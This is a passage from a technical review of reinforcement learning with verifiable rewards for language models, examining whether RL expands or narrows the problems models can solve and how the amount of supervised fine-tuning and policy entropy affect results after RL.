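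Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that RL can extend the set of problems a model can solve. They trained only on prompts where all eight samples had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal for such groups, but their version gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, so training shifted probability from the sampled wrong answers to all other outputs. Training only on prompts with more successes tended to reduce pass@256.

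Part of the improvement may have come from making rare successes more common, rather than from solving problems the model could not solve before. If a model has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it will still fail eight times in a row 87% of the time. Chen and colleagues also used only one 7-billion-parameter model and one run per method.

### Does longer training recover the losses?

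Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that shrinkage and expansion occur at different stages of training. At first, the policy mostly samples answers to which it already assigns high probability. Training reinforces the good ones, while a better but rare answer gains little probability or loses some. As the probability of the reinforced answers approaches one, their updates shrink. When the better answer is occasionally sampled, it then has a higher advantage than the reinforced answers, and its probability starts to rise.

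The earlier three-strategy example followed the same course from its sharpened start, but it used exact gradients. In a real run, the second stage begins only if the policy still samples the better answer often enough to learn from it.

Ordinary training runs have often gone the other way, with gains coming early and losses building up later. Chen and colleagues' run followed this pattern, and Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On OlympiadBench, the number of problems gained fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 70% to 73% partway through training, then ended at 67%. These runs show no sign of a second stage beginning, though they may have been too short to reach one.

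ProRL, the best-known attempt to make longer training work, argues that prolonged RL can expand what a model can do. It uses a KL penalty, looser clipping and selected training prompts to keep the policy exploring. It also periodically replaces the reference policy with a more recent one, so that the penalty stops pulling the policy towards the original model.

Wu and colleagues' tests of the ProRL models support part of the argument. On three puzzle tasks, the first version stayed ahead of its starting model even at the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 problems that the second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the view that RL has more to add in areas where the starting model had less training. The second version was trained for longer and gained more problems than the first (48 against 36), but it also lost more (175 against 163).

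Olmo 3 is a more favourable case. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter model after SFT, then after preference training, and finally after RL. RL raised average pass@1 across six mathematics benchmarks from 50.8% to 61.3%, and average pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%. The entropy of the first calculation in a solution, a rough measure of how varied the model's first steps are, fell only from 1.27 to 1.14 nats.

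Zhou and Li compared Olmo 3 with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size that was trained with RL directly from the base model. During RL, the Qwen2.5 model's first-calculation entropy fell from 1.06 to 0.74 nats, while its pass@64 barely changed, from 75.4% to 76.0%. This shows that RL can raise accuracy without reducing coverage at $k = 64$. The comparison can't show that the extra stages protected Olmo 3, because the two models also differ in their pretraining, data and RL recipe.

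### Adding solutions from a teacher

RL learns little from a problem that the policy never solves, so some methods supply a solution from outside. Wu and colleagues found that training on supplied solutions can extend coverage even without RL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems with either SFT or DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems in one attempt and the SFT model solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model solved 55.2%, the base model 63.2%, and the SFT model 66.9%. SFT matched or exceeded the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four.

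Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combine a small amount of SFT with RL. They first sample each training problem 256 times to find which ones the model can barely solve and which it can't solve at all. A teacher then writes solutions to ten problems of each kind, the model learns to imitate them, and GRPO trains it on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeat the process three times.

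Across five models and three benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues counted 538 problems that the starting models failed, 226 of which became solvable after training. Since 350 problems were unsolved after training, the trained models must have failed about 38 that the starting models could solve, far fewer than the 226 gained.

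Some of the figures should be read with caution. The pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the problem-level count is 86. Another starting model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for reasoning, solved no AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% with 256 attempts. That is low for a model of its kind, and part of its gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the required form. Because the teacher's solutions come from outside the policy, the results show that a small amount of outside help can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but they don't show that RL can do so alone.

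### Are lost solutions erased or just not begun?

A model that no longer solves a problem may have forgotten how to carry out the solution, or may no longer begin it. Zhou and Li used Countdown to distinguish these possibilities. In this puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, and a program can list every valid solution. Zhou and Li grouped the solutions by their first number and operation, which they call the "entrance", so all solutions beginning "4 ×" belong together.

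The model was Qwen2.5-3B, trained with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that estimates advantages with a second network instead of a group average. Coverage here is the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts per problem.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage of valid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

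Whether RL shrank the model's range depends on which checkpoint is the baseline. The final model is better than the base model on all three measures. But fewer than 3% of the base model's responses had the required format, so much of the early improvement probably came from learning the format. The model had learned it by step 50, and between then and the end of training it lost two-thirds of its coverage. Even on 58 problems that it solved at both checkpoints, coverage fell from 56% to 29%.

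Zhou and Li then gave the model a chosen opening for a solution, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and had it write the rest. At step 275, the model produced a valid solution with that opening 1.8% of the time on its own and 21.2% of the time when given it. They take this as evidence that the model can still complete solutions that it no longer starts.

The twelvefold rise is not very informative by itself, because supplying any entrance that the model rarely chooses would raise the completion rate. Without help, the model has to choose the entrance and then finish correctly, so the 1.8% is the product of two probabilities. Supplying the entrance removes the first. Comparisons with random choice and with the model at step 50 are more informative. Picking at random among the possible continuations would succeed about 7% of the time, and the model at step 50 succeeded only 11.3% of the time with the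 same help. Training had therefore improved the model's ability to finish solutions that it was becoming less likely to start.

A similar test on a model trained with GRPO showed a smaller effect. At the end of training, its completion rate was 10.4% without an entrance and 18.8% with one. The early checkpoint's rate with an entrance was 13.1%. In the PPO run, the model had used 28 entrances at step 50 that it never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When given those entrances, it completed 47.5% of solutions at step 50 and 52.9% at step 275, a difference small enough to be noise.

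Token probabilities also fell most near the start of valid solutions. Zhou and Li compared an early and a late checkpoint of the PPO run. The log-probability of valid solutions fell by an average of 4.50 nats per token up to the first operation, and by 0.28 nats per token over the rest of the solution. A drop of 4.50 nats makes a token about 90 times less likely.

These results conflict with Liu's model, which treats success rates as fixed. RL made the policy better at carrying out its strategies while making some of them rarer. If the improvement is large enough, a policy can use a strategy less often and still solve more problems with it.

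Countdown solutions have only 6 to 10 tokens left after the entrance, whereas longer mathematics problems have more places to go wrong. Zhou and Li gave an RL-trained model first calculations that its base model had used but the trained model no longer did. The trained model went on to a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 71% of the time on MATH500. However, other experiments in the study found that carrying out the solution becomes a second obstacle as the remaining work gets longer.

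A model that could finish a solution still fails if it never starts it. In the PPO run, the model at step 275 failed to solve 33 problems that it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each. In a new round of RL from the step-275 checkpoint, the model would almost never earn a reward on those problems. But it would only have to relearn how to start the solutions, not how to finish them. Blending the later model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint restores some coverage, as the discussion of remedies explains.

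### What pass@k leaves out

Pass@k measures which problems a model can solve, not how many ways it can solve them. Zhou and Li describe a word problem about baking cookies that every model they tested could solve. Ten of the Qwen2.5 base model's 59 correct responses worked backwards from the final number of cookies. After RL, none of its 64 responses did, and 53 set up the same kind of equation. Pass@64 was perfect both before and after RL, so a policy can lose most of its strategy entropy without any drop in pass@k.

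Lucky guesses can distort the comparison too. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would be right 0.1% of the time. Its pass@256 would be 23%, and its pass@8,192 would be almost 100%. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a model whose wrong answers vary more has more chances to hit the right number. This could favour base models, because Wu and colleagues found that RL made final answers less varied in every comparison they ran. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 attempts, and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. The gap is three problems out of 30, and lucky guesses might account for some of it.

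Guessing does not explain the whole effect. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model had solved less than 5% of the time. For the base model, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one response with sound reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the base model had five of six and the trained model four of six. These samples are small, but the base model's solutions were no less sound than the trained model's. Base models also overtook trained models on programming problems, where it is much harder to pass a full set of tests by luck.

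The number of attempts also affects which problems count as unsolvable. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of around 1%, and even 8,192 straight failures can't rule out a rate of 0.03%. "Unsolvable" in these studies means that no solution appeared within the sampling budget. A problem can also count as solvable at $k = 8{,}192$ and still be useless for RL, because a policy learning from groups of eight samples needs to succeed far more often. How well pass@k predicts the result of later training is therefore a separate question, which the next section covers.

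The scoring rule can also change a base model's measured score before RL. Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any of its marked answers was right, not just the one in the expected place, and base models' scores went up on every benchmark. Part of RL's usual gain in pass@1 therefore comes from learning how to present an answer.

The models in these studies have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, many are from the Qwen family, and most of the RL runs used mathematics problems with a fixed checker. The results are good evidence that ordinary RLVR often leaves small open models unable to solve some problems they could solve before. They do not establish a limit on what RL can teach a larger system with longer training, more varied tasks or tools that return new information. Yue and colleagues suggest continued scaling and interaction over several turns as ways to overcome the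 limits they observed.

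## Do the checkpoints that score best before reinforcement learning finish worse?

Sometimes they do, but checkpoints that score higher before RL more often score higher afterwards too. Researchers test this by running the same RL on several checkpoints of one model, usually with different amounts or kinds of SFT. This is the most direct test of the claim that starting from a low-entropy policy leads to a worse final result, although extra SFT changes more than entropy.

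### How well the score after SFT predicts the final score

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, made the largest of these comparisons, with hundreds of models and more than a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B on worked solutions to mathematics problems, varying the number of examples, their length and the number of epochs. They then trained the models with GRPO and measured average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks.

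In one group of Llama models, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL, a correlation of about 0.66. Better SFT checkpoints therefore tended to finish better. A developer who always picked the top scorer would do better than chance but would often miss the best starting point.

Repeating the same examples during SFT was one way to raise a model's score before RL without raising its score afterward. Mistral's score after SFT kept improving for up to four epochs, while its score after RL levelled off after two. On MATH-500, Llama models trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5 points lower after SFT than models trained on repeated ones, but about 6 points higher after RL. SFT also raised Qwen3 4B's score substantially, but its score after RL stayed the same with some SFT datasets and fell below the untouched base model's with others.

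Some repetition helped, though. For the same amount of SFT, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. Repetition seems to become harmful once a model has little left to learn from its examples.

Short examples had a similar effect to heavy repetition. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on random ones, but the models scored significantly lower after RL. Kang and colleagues point out that short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so the model learns them more easily but learns less from them. Training on them is therefore close to sharpening in the strict sense. But short solutions also contain less reasoning to imitate, which could limit later RL regardless of entropy.

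### Held-out loss and pass@64 predict better

Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 and held-out loss ranked checkpoints better than pass@1 did. Held-out loss is the SFT loss on example solutions that they kept out of training. The table gives the rank correlation between the actual final score and the one predicted from each measurement.

| What varied | Predictor | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
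|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Pass@1 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Choice of examples | Pass@64 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Each figure comes from only 10 to 17 SFT models, but the pattern is the same in both families. The last two rows have no entry for held-out loss because models trained on different datasets have no common held-out set for a fair comparison.

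Held-out loss can rise while accuracy improves. Suppose a problem has two valid next steps, and half the held-out solutions take each. A policy that gives both steps a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 at that point. A policy that gives one step 0.99 and the other 0.01 has an average loss of 2.31, even if it solves the problem just as often. Held-out loss therefore rises when a policy loses valid alternatives, which pass@1 does not measure, but it also rises when the policy becomes confidently wrong.

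A high pass@64 means that GRPO can learn from many of the problems. For example, a model that solves a problem 4% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and a 48% chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16, the group size in these experiments.

Both results fit the idea that a loss of variety harms later RL. But Kang and colleagues did not include entropy among their predictors, so they don't show that entropy is responsible.

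### A series of checkpoints that changed places

Aphale and Liu, whose formula for GRPO's reward variance appeared earlier, did measure entropy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved five checkpoints, from 1.0 to 5.8 epochs. They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps on about 1,100 other problems, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. The reward depended only on whether a program passed all its tests. They repeated the whole experiment with three random seeds, and tested four of the five fine-tuning lengths on a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

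The table gives averages over the three seeds. The "peak" column shows the highest pass@10 during RL, from 20 samples per problem. The last two columns come from a larger evaluation with 128 samples per problem.

| Model and SFT epochs | Entropy (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 before RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
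| Qwen, 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| Qwen, 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| Qwen, 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| Qwen, 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |
| DeepSeek, 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 | 0.838 | 0.841 |
| DeepSeek, 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 | 0.860 | 0.884 |
| DeepSeek, 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.881 | 0.852 | 0.870 |
| DeepSeek, 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 | 0.854 | 0.875 |

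For Qwen, more SFT raised pass@1 before RL but lowered entropy and the peak that RL reached. The checkpoint with 5.8 epochs of SFT had the best pass@1 before RL and the worst peak. In the run that the paper describes step by step, the 1.0-epoch checkpoint peaked at step 250, while the 5.8-epoch checkpoint peaked at step 50 and then declined.

DeepSeek showed no such reversal. Its entropy fell by 54%, compared with 47% for Qwen, but every checkpoint improved under RL and all finished within about four points of each other. Aphale and Liu attribute this to DeepSeek's higher success rate. Most groups of eight contain only failures when the success rate is below 0.083, and DeepSeek's was at least four times that. The models also differ in size, pretraining and starting entropy, so the comparison can't show which difference prevented a reversal in DeepSeek.

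For Qwen, the 1.0-epoch checkpoint leads the 5.8-epoch one by 32.5 points at their peaks, but by only 4.4 in the larger evaluation after RL. With 40 test problems, 4.4 points is less than two problems. The order still reverses, because the 5.8-epoch checkpoint led by 3.7 points before RL. The 1.9-epoch checkpoint finishes best, and all five Qwen checkpoints have a lower pass@10 after RL than before.

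The two sets of scores are also hard to reconcile. The 5.8-epoch checkpoint finishes at 0.553 in the larger evaluation, above its peak of 0.481 in the smaller one. Drawing 128 samples instead of 20 makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't raise it on average, so something else must differ between the evaluations. The evidence that deep SFT made this model respond worse to RL is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

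### How much of the reversal does entropy explain?

Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the first token of the response, which takes one pass through the model and no sampling. This measures how uncertain the model is about how to begin, which may or may not reflect how varied its programs are. Before RL, the 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint still solved 89.7% of the test problems within 64 attempts, compared with 93.2% for the 1.0-epoch checkpoint.

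Across the 15 Qwen runs, after adjusting for differences between seeds, peak pass@10 had a rank correlation of +0.69 with starting entropy and −0.75 with starting pass@1. Pass@1 was therefore at least as informative as entropy in these runs, provided one knew to prefer the lowest score, although Aphale and Liu conclude in their conference slides that entropy is the better predictor. Preferring the lowest score would fail on Kang and colleagues' models, where a higher pass@1 went with a better result.

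The number of SFT epochs predicted the outcome better than either measurement. In the seed averages, peak pass@10 falls with every increase in epochs. Entropy, however, is higher in the 3.8-epoch checkpoint than in the 1.9-epoch and 2.9-epoch ones. If entropy were the cause, the 3.8-epoch checkpoint should have trained better than those two, but it trained worse than both on both measures of the final result. These are the only comparisons in the Qwen series where entropy and the amount of SFT predict opposite results, though the entropy differences are small and vary between seeds.

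The proposed screening rule has the same problem. Aphale and Liu suggest rejecting any checkpoint with starting entropy below 0.18 nats, and stopping a run if its entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. In the seed they used to set these limits, the starting-entropy rule rejects the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which finished best in the larger evaluation. Both rules accept the 3.8-epoch checkpoint, which finished second from last. They do catch the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, and the starting-entropy rule correctly passes all four DeepSeek averages. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, a review of how developers manage RL runs, lists entropy screening beside held-out loss and large-$k$ pass@k as a way to choose checkpoints. There is much less evidence for entropy screening than for the other two, and Aphale and Liu say the exact cut-off applies only to their Qwen series.

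### Why vanishing gradients are not enough

Aphale and Liu explain the decline as a cycle in which a low-entropy policy writes nearly identical programs, so its groups of samples give GRPO no learning signal and the policy deteriorates further.

The early part of the decline happened before this cycle could have begun. In the run with published step-by-step figures, the 5.8-epoch checkpoint's pass@1 fell from 0.187 before RL to 0.085 at step 50 and 0.020 at step 200. More than half of that fall happened while the success rate was still above the 0.083 threshold. However, the threshold applies to the problems the model trains on, and these success rates come from separate test problems. Aphale and Liu chose the training problems so that a mid-series checkpoint would succeed on some attempts and fail on others.

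A missing gradient leaves a policy unchanged, so it can explain why accuracy fails to recover but not why it drops. Aphale and Liu suggest, but did not test, that the drop comes from leftover momentum in the optimiser and from weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's parameters. The policy also partly recovered after step 200, with pass@10 rising from 0.176 to 0.331, which would not happen if the policy were frozen.

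The scores at step 200 also conflict with the idea that the policy was writing identical programs. A policy that repeated one program for each problem would have a pass@10 close to its pass@1. With a pass@1 of 0.020, the highest possible pass@10 is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or 0.183, and a policy reaches it only if it solves every problem 2% of the time. The actual pass@10 was 0.176, so the policy had become bad at nearly all the problems, but its rare successes were spread widely over them.

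Aphale and Liu used their formula for reward variance to predict each starting checkpoint's signal from its pass@1. Checkpoints with more predicted signal tended to do worse after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of −0.75. All five started at about twice the threshold, so a lack of initial signal cannot explain the differences between them.

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics for either 2 or 32 epochs. Average token entropy was 0.184 nats after 2 epochs and 0.024 after 32, while pass@1 on MATH-500 was nearly the same, at 15.2% and 15.8%. Throughout RL, the 32-epoch model had larger gradients, but its weights changed less and its reward improved less.

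The earlier proof that low entropy limits the gradient doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the gradient with respect to the logits. The gradient with respect to the weights can still be large if small changes in the weights move the logits a long way. Large gradients can move the weights very little when they keep changing direction, because common optimisers divide each step by the gradient's recent size. Liu and colleagues describe the problem as a loss of plasticity, meaning that RL can no longer reshape the model effectively. They found that heavy SFT had moved a small share of the weights unusually far from the base model, and they regard low entropy as one symptom of that damage.

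### Drift from the base model

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, also found that the best-scoring SFT checkpoint was often not the best start for RL. They attribute this to "distributional forgetting", in which SFT pulls the model too far from the base model's distribution before the usual signs of overfitting appear. They recommend using entropy and self-BLEU to decide when to stop SFT. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's responses to the same prompt overlap in wording. On mathematics, the checkpoints with the greatest diversity consistently performed best after RL.

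A peak in diversity implies that a moderate amount of SFT is best, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that two epochs often beat one. The least-trained checkpoint need not be the best, even when it has the highest entropy. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a checkpoint with less SFT than the 2-epoch model had more entropy (0.281 nats) but gained less from repeated attempts, so choosing a checkpoint by entropy would have given a different result from choosing by the other measure of diversity, the gain from repeated attempts.

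Distance from the base model doesn't reliably predict how well a model finishes after RL either. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, added a KL penalty to SFT to keep Qwen3-1.7B close to its base version, then trained it with RL on logic puzzles. Final pass@1 was 30% with ordinary SFT, 42.75% with a weak penalty, 22.5% with a stronger one and 8.75% with the strongest. Too much drift may be harmful, but a model that barely moves has also learned little from the examples. In other runs, their proposed SFT method moved models further from the base than ordinary SFT did, and those models finished better.

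### A mismatch between the examples and the model's own samples

Zhang and colleagues' own explanation is that the example solutions come from a teacher. In SFT the model continues the teacher's text, but in RL it has to continue its own. If an example has a good opening that only the teacher can finish, SFT makes the model more likely to start a solution it can't complete.

Zhang and colleagues' method, PEAR, multiplies the loss on each token by the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's for everything that comes after it. Suppose that, after a certain step in a solution, the teacher writes the next two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the student would write them with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05. The teacher then continues this way 72% of the time, and the student 0.5% of the time. Ordinary SFT still gives the step its full weight, but PEAR gives it a weight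 of 0.005/0.72, or about 0.007, so the student hardly learns it. This example leaves out PEAR's limits on how large or small the weights can get.

All four models in the main comparison had a higher average pass@1 on mathematics after PEAR and RL than after ordinary SFT and the same RL. The gains were 4 to 6 points for three models and 25 points for the fourth, whose earlier training came from a different family of models. Zhang and colleagues expected the mismatch to be greatest in that case. When they weighted each token only by its own probability ratio, ignoring what followed, average accuracy fell below that of ordinary SFT for three of four model sizes. This supports the idea that it matters whether the student can complete a solution it has begun.

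Most of this SFT ran for a single epoch, so checkpoints can change rank without the heavy repetition that Aphale and Liu studied. Among versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained with different SFT loss functions, one fell from 20% on the logic puzzles before RL to 10% after it, while the version with the weak KL penalty rose from 10% to 42.75%.

These comparisons are noisy. Most of the scores are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that each is based on 80 graded answers. A score of 20% would then have a standard error of about 4.5 points. One loss function tied for second from last on Qwen3-1.7B but came second on Qwen3-4B.

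Higher pass@128 before RL went with worse results afterward here, whereas higher pass@64 went with better results in Kang and colleagues' work. The six Qwen3-1.7B versions that solved 47.5% to 60% of the puzzles in 128 attempts finished RL at 10% to 21%. Three that solved only 20% to 32.5% finished at 22.5% to 45%. But two of those three have a pass@128 below their pass@8, which is impossible for a single set of samples, so the measurements can't all be comparable. Kang and colleagues varied the data and length of ordinary SFT, whereas these models differ in their loss functions. Pass@k may therefore rank checkpoints well within one method but poorly between methods.

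The mismatch account has trouble explaining Kang and colleagues' results with short solutions. These solutions were closer to the models' own writing, so they should have prepared the models well for RL, but the models trained on them finished worse. An example probably needs to be both learnable for the student model and worth learning.

Software differences can also make a higher-scoring checkpoint finish worse. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, taught a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to run code while reasoning, then started RL from checkpoints taken after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. The 16-epoch checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the 8-epoch one, but its RL run collapsed. The program that generates responses and the program that computes updates assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and this difference was about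 five times as large at 16 epochs as at 8. The run from the 1-epoch checkpoint also collapsed. Cheng and colleagues say the model had learned to call the code tool often but not how to use it well, and that RL amplified its mistakes.

### Cases where more SFT did no harm

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), RL worked poorly after 1,000 steps of SFT and much better after 2,000. Results peaked at around 3,000 steps, and the model remained trainable even when it fitted its SFT examples very closely. SFT in that experiment taught the skills that RL then had to combine, so a checkpoint with too little SFT lacked them.

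*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares SFT methods on three models. The method with the strongest checkpoints generally also finished best after RL. On tasks unlike the SFT data, another method often gained more during RL but did not catch up.

*PriFT* (2026) reports that one SFT method produced a stronger checkpoint than ordinary SFT, but that this checkpoint gained less from RL, especially on pass@16. The smaller gain is weak evidence of a worse starting point for RL, because a model that starts with a higher score has less room to improve. The stronger checkpoint would be the worse choice only if its final score after RL were lower.

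### Is entropy a cause or a marker of overtraining?

None of these studies compares checkpoints that differ in entropy but have the same accuracy and amount of SFT. *SignalReasoner* (2026), for instance, reports that RL on a 3-billion-parameter model gave worse results from the last SFT checkpoint than from an earlier one. It attributes this to low entropy but doesn't separate entropy from the other effects of the extra training.

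Liu and colleagues' 2-epoch and 32-epoch models come closest to isolating the effect of entropy, because they have almost the same pass@1 but an eightfold difference in entropy. The sharper model gained less from reinforcement learning, but its weights had also moved much further from the base model, and Liu and colleagues propose this movement as the cause.

Raising entropy does not reliably help. When Aphale and Liu used SFT with softened targets to raise the entropy of the 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint, it trained even worse (see the discussion of remedies). This doesn't show that entropy is irrelevant, because the method spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense in context.

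Four of Zhang and colleagues' loss functions incidentally test the effect of sharpening. Two train only on tokens to which the model already gives a high probability, which should mainly make those tokens more likely, and two train only on tokens with a low probability. On Qwen3-4B, the versions trained on likely tokens finished RL at 42.5% and 58.8%, those trained on unlikely tokens at 38.75% and 26.25%, and ordinary SFT at 42.5%. Sharpening did no visible harm there, though Zhang and colleagues did not report the entropy of these checkpoints. On Qwen3-1.7B, training on likely tokens and training on unlikely tokens finished about level.

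Low entropy after long SFT is best treated as a warning sign, because it tends to accompany damage to later RL. Some of that damage probably comes from lost variety, since held-out loss and pass@64 both worsen when a model loses alternatives, and both predicted the final result well in the largest study. But the same overtraining also shifts the model's weights, teaches it to begin solutions it can't finish, and makes the training software less consistent. Any of these could lower the final score even if entropy didn't fall. A direct test would lower one checkpoint's entropy by rescaling its logits, without further SFT, then run identical RL on it and on an unmodified checkpoint of equal accuracy.

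## When does a sharper starting policy help?

A sharper start can lead to a better final model when sharpening removes mistakes and leaves valid alternatives in place. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Diversity or Precision?*, where they changed entropy during pretraining instead of fine-tuning. After RL, their sharper models were more accurate than ordinary ones at all three sizes tested.

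### Sharpening during pretraining

Next-token prediction is equivalent to a form of RL in which each token is a complete episode. If the model gives the token in the training text a probability of $p$, cross-entropy loss corresponds to a reward of $1/p$ for that token and zero for every other. Wu and colleagues replaced $1/p$ with

$$r(p) = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{(1-p)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary pretraining. A negative $\beta$ raises the reward and concentrates probability on the correct token, while a positive one lowers the reward and leaves the distribution flatter. At $p = 0.5$, the reward is 2 in ordinary pretraining, 2.28 at $\beta = -0.25$ and 1.63 at $\beta = 0.5$. At $p = 0.01$, these settings change the reward by only 1% or 2%.

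Because rare tokens gain so little, a negative $\beta$ works differently from repeated SFT. Suppose two good continuations each follow a certain passage 45% of the time, and 100 rare tokens share the other 10%. An ordinary model that fits this passage perfectly gives the rare tokens that same 10%. With $\beta = -0.25$, the updates balance when the rare tokens' total share is 8.9%, and with $\beta = 0.5$, they balance at 12%. The two good continuations stay equally likely in every case, so sharpening with a negative $\beta$ takes probability from the rare tokens rather than from one of the good continuations.

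Two other settings base the reward for a wrong token on its rank. One gives −0.1 to every wrong token outside the model's top 100, which further lowers the probability of these unlikely tokens. The other gives +0.1 to wrong tokens inside the top 100, which protects plausible alternatives.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and two mixture-of-experts models, which have 10 and 20 billion parameters but use only about 0.5 and 1 billion of them for each token. They trained each model on 600 billion tokens of text, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO on mathematics without a KL penalty. In pretraining, all the settings reached similar perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but their entropies differed. The table gives accuracy and pass@64 after RL, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

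| Pretraining setting | 4B accuracy | 4B pass@64 | 10B accuracy | 10B pass@64 | 20B accuracy | 20B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy ($\beta = -0.25$) | 21.3% | 50.4% | 16.2% | 50.8% | 36.1% | 67.5% |
| Ordinary ($\beta = 0$) | 20.5% | 51.0% | 14.4% | 47.5% | 34.8% | 65.6% |
| High entropy ($\beta = 0.5$) | 21.4% | 50.1% | 14.5% | 49.6% | 32.4% | 68.0% |
| Penalty on unlikely wrong tokens | 21.3% | 51.2% | 16.5% | 49.9% | 36.0% | 67.6% |
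| Reward for likely wrong tokens | 21.2% | 50.3% | 14.7% | 49.4% | 34.1% | 64.6% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a precise prior gives RL a better space to explore than a high-entropy one. The two larger models support this, with accuracy 1.7 and 3.7 points higher in the low-entropy setting. At 4 billion parameters the two settings tie, because the high-entropy model caught up in the last 100 steps. The high-entropy 20-billion-parameter model also has the best pass@64, by half a point. Gaps of a point or less are weak evidence, because each setting had only one RL run and three of the benchmarks contain only 30 or 40 problems.

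The sharper models trailed early in training and took the lead later. After 100 steps, the low-entropy 20-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 23.7%, against 25.6% for the ordinary one, and it moved ahead only around step 400. At 10 billion parameters, the low-entropy model was also last at step 100. This is the opposite of the worry that a sharp start brings early reward but a worse endpoint.

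Part of the low-entropy model's advantage may come from knowledge instead of entropy. Before RL, the low-entropy 20-billion-parameter model already had a pass@64 of 66.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.1% for the ordinary model and 64.8% for the high-entropy one. The 10-billion-parameter models make a fairer comparison because their pass@64 scores before RL were nearly the same, at 55.5%, 55.7% and 54.9%. Among these, the low-entropy model was still the most accurate after RL.

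### Useful and useless entropy

In these experiments, the models trained with $\beta = 0.5$ started RL with high entropy, but it collapsed early and their responses became much shorter. A high-entropy starting policy can also have little to explore.

Suppose two policies write 200-token solutions, and both average 0.035 nats of entropy per token. The "branching" policy makes ten choices, each between two equally likely and equally sound options, and writes every other token with certainty. One choice is between method A and method B. The "noisy" policy always uses method A, but at every token it has a 0.25% chance of writing one of a thousand tokens that make no sense there.

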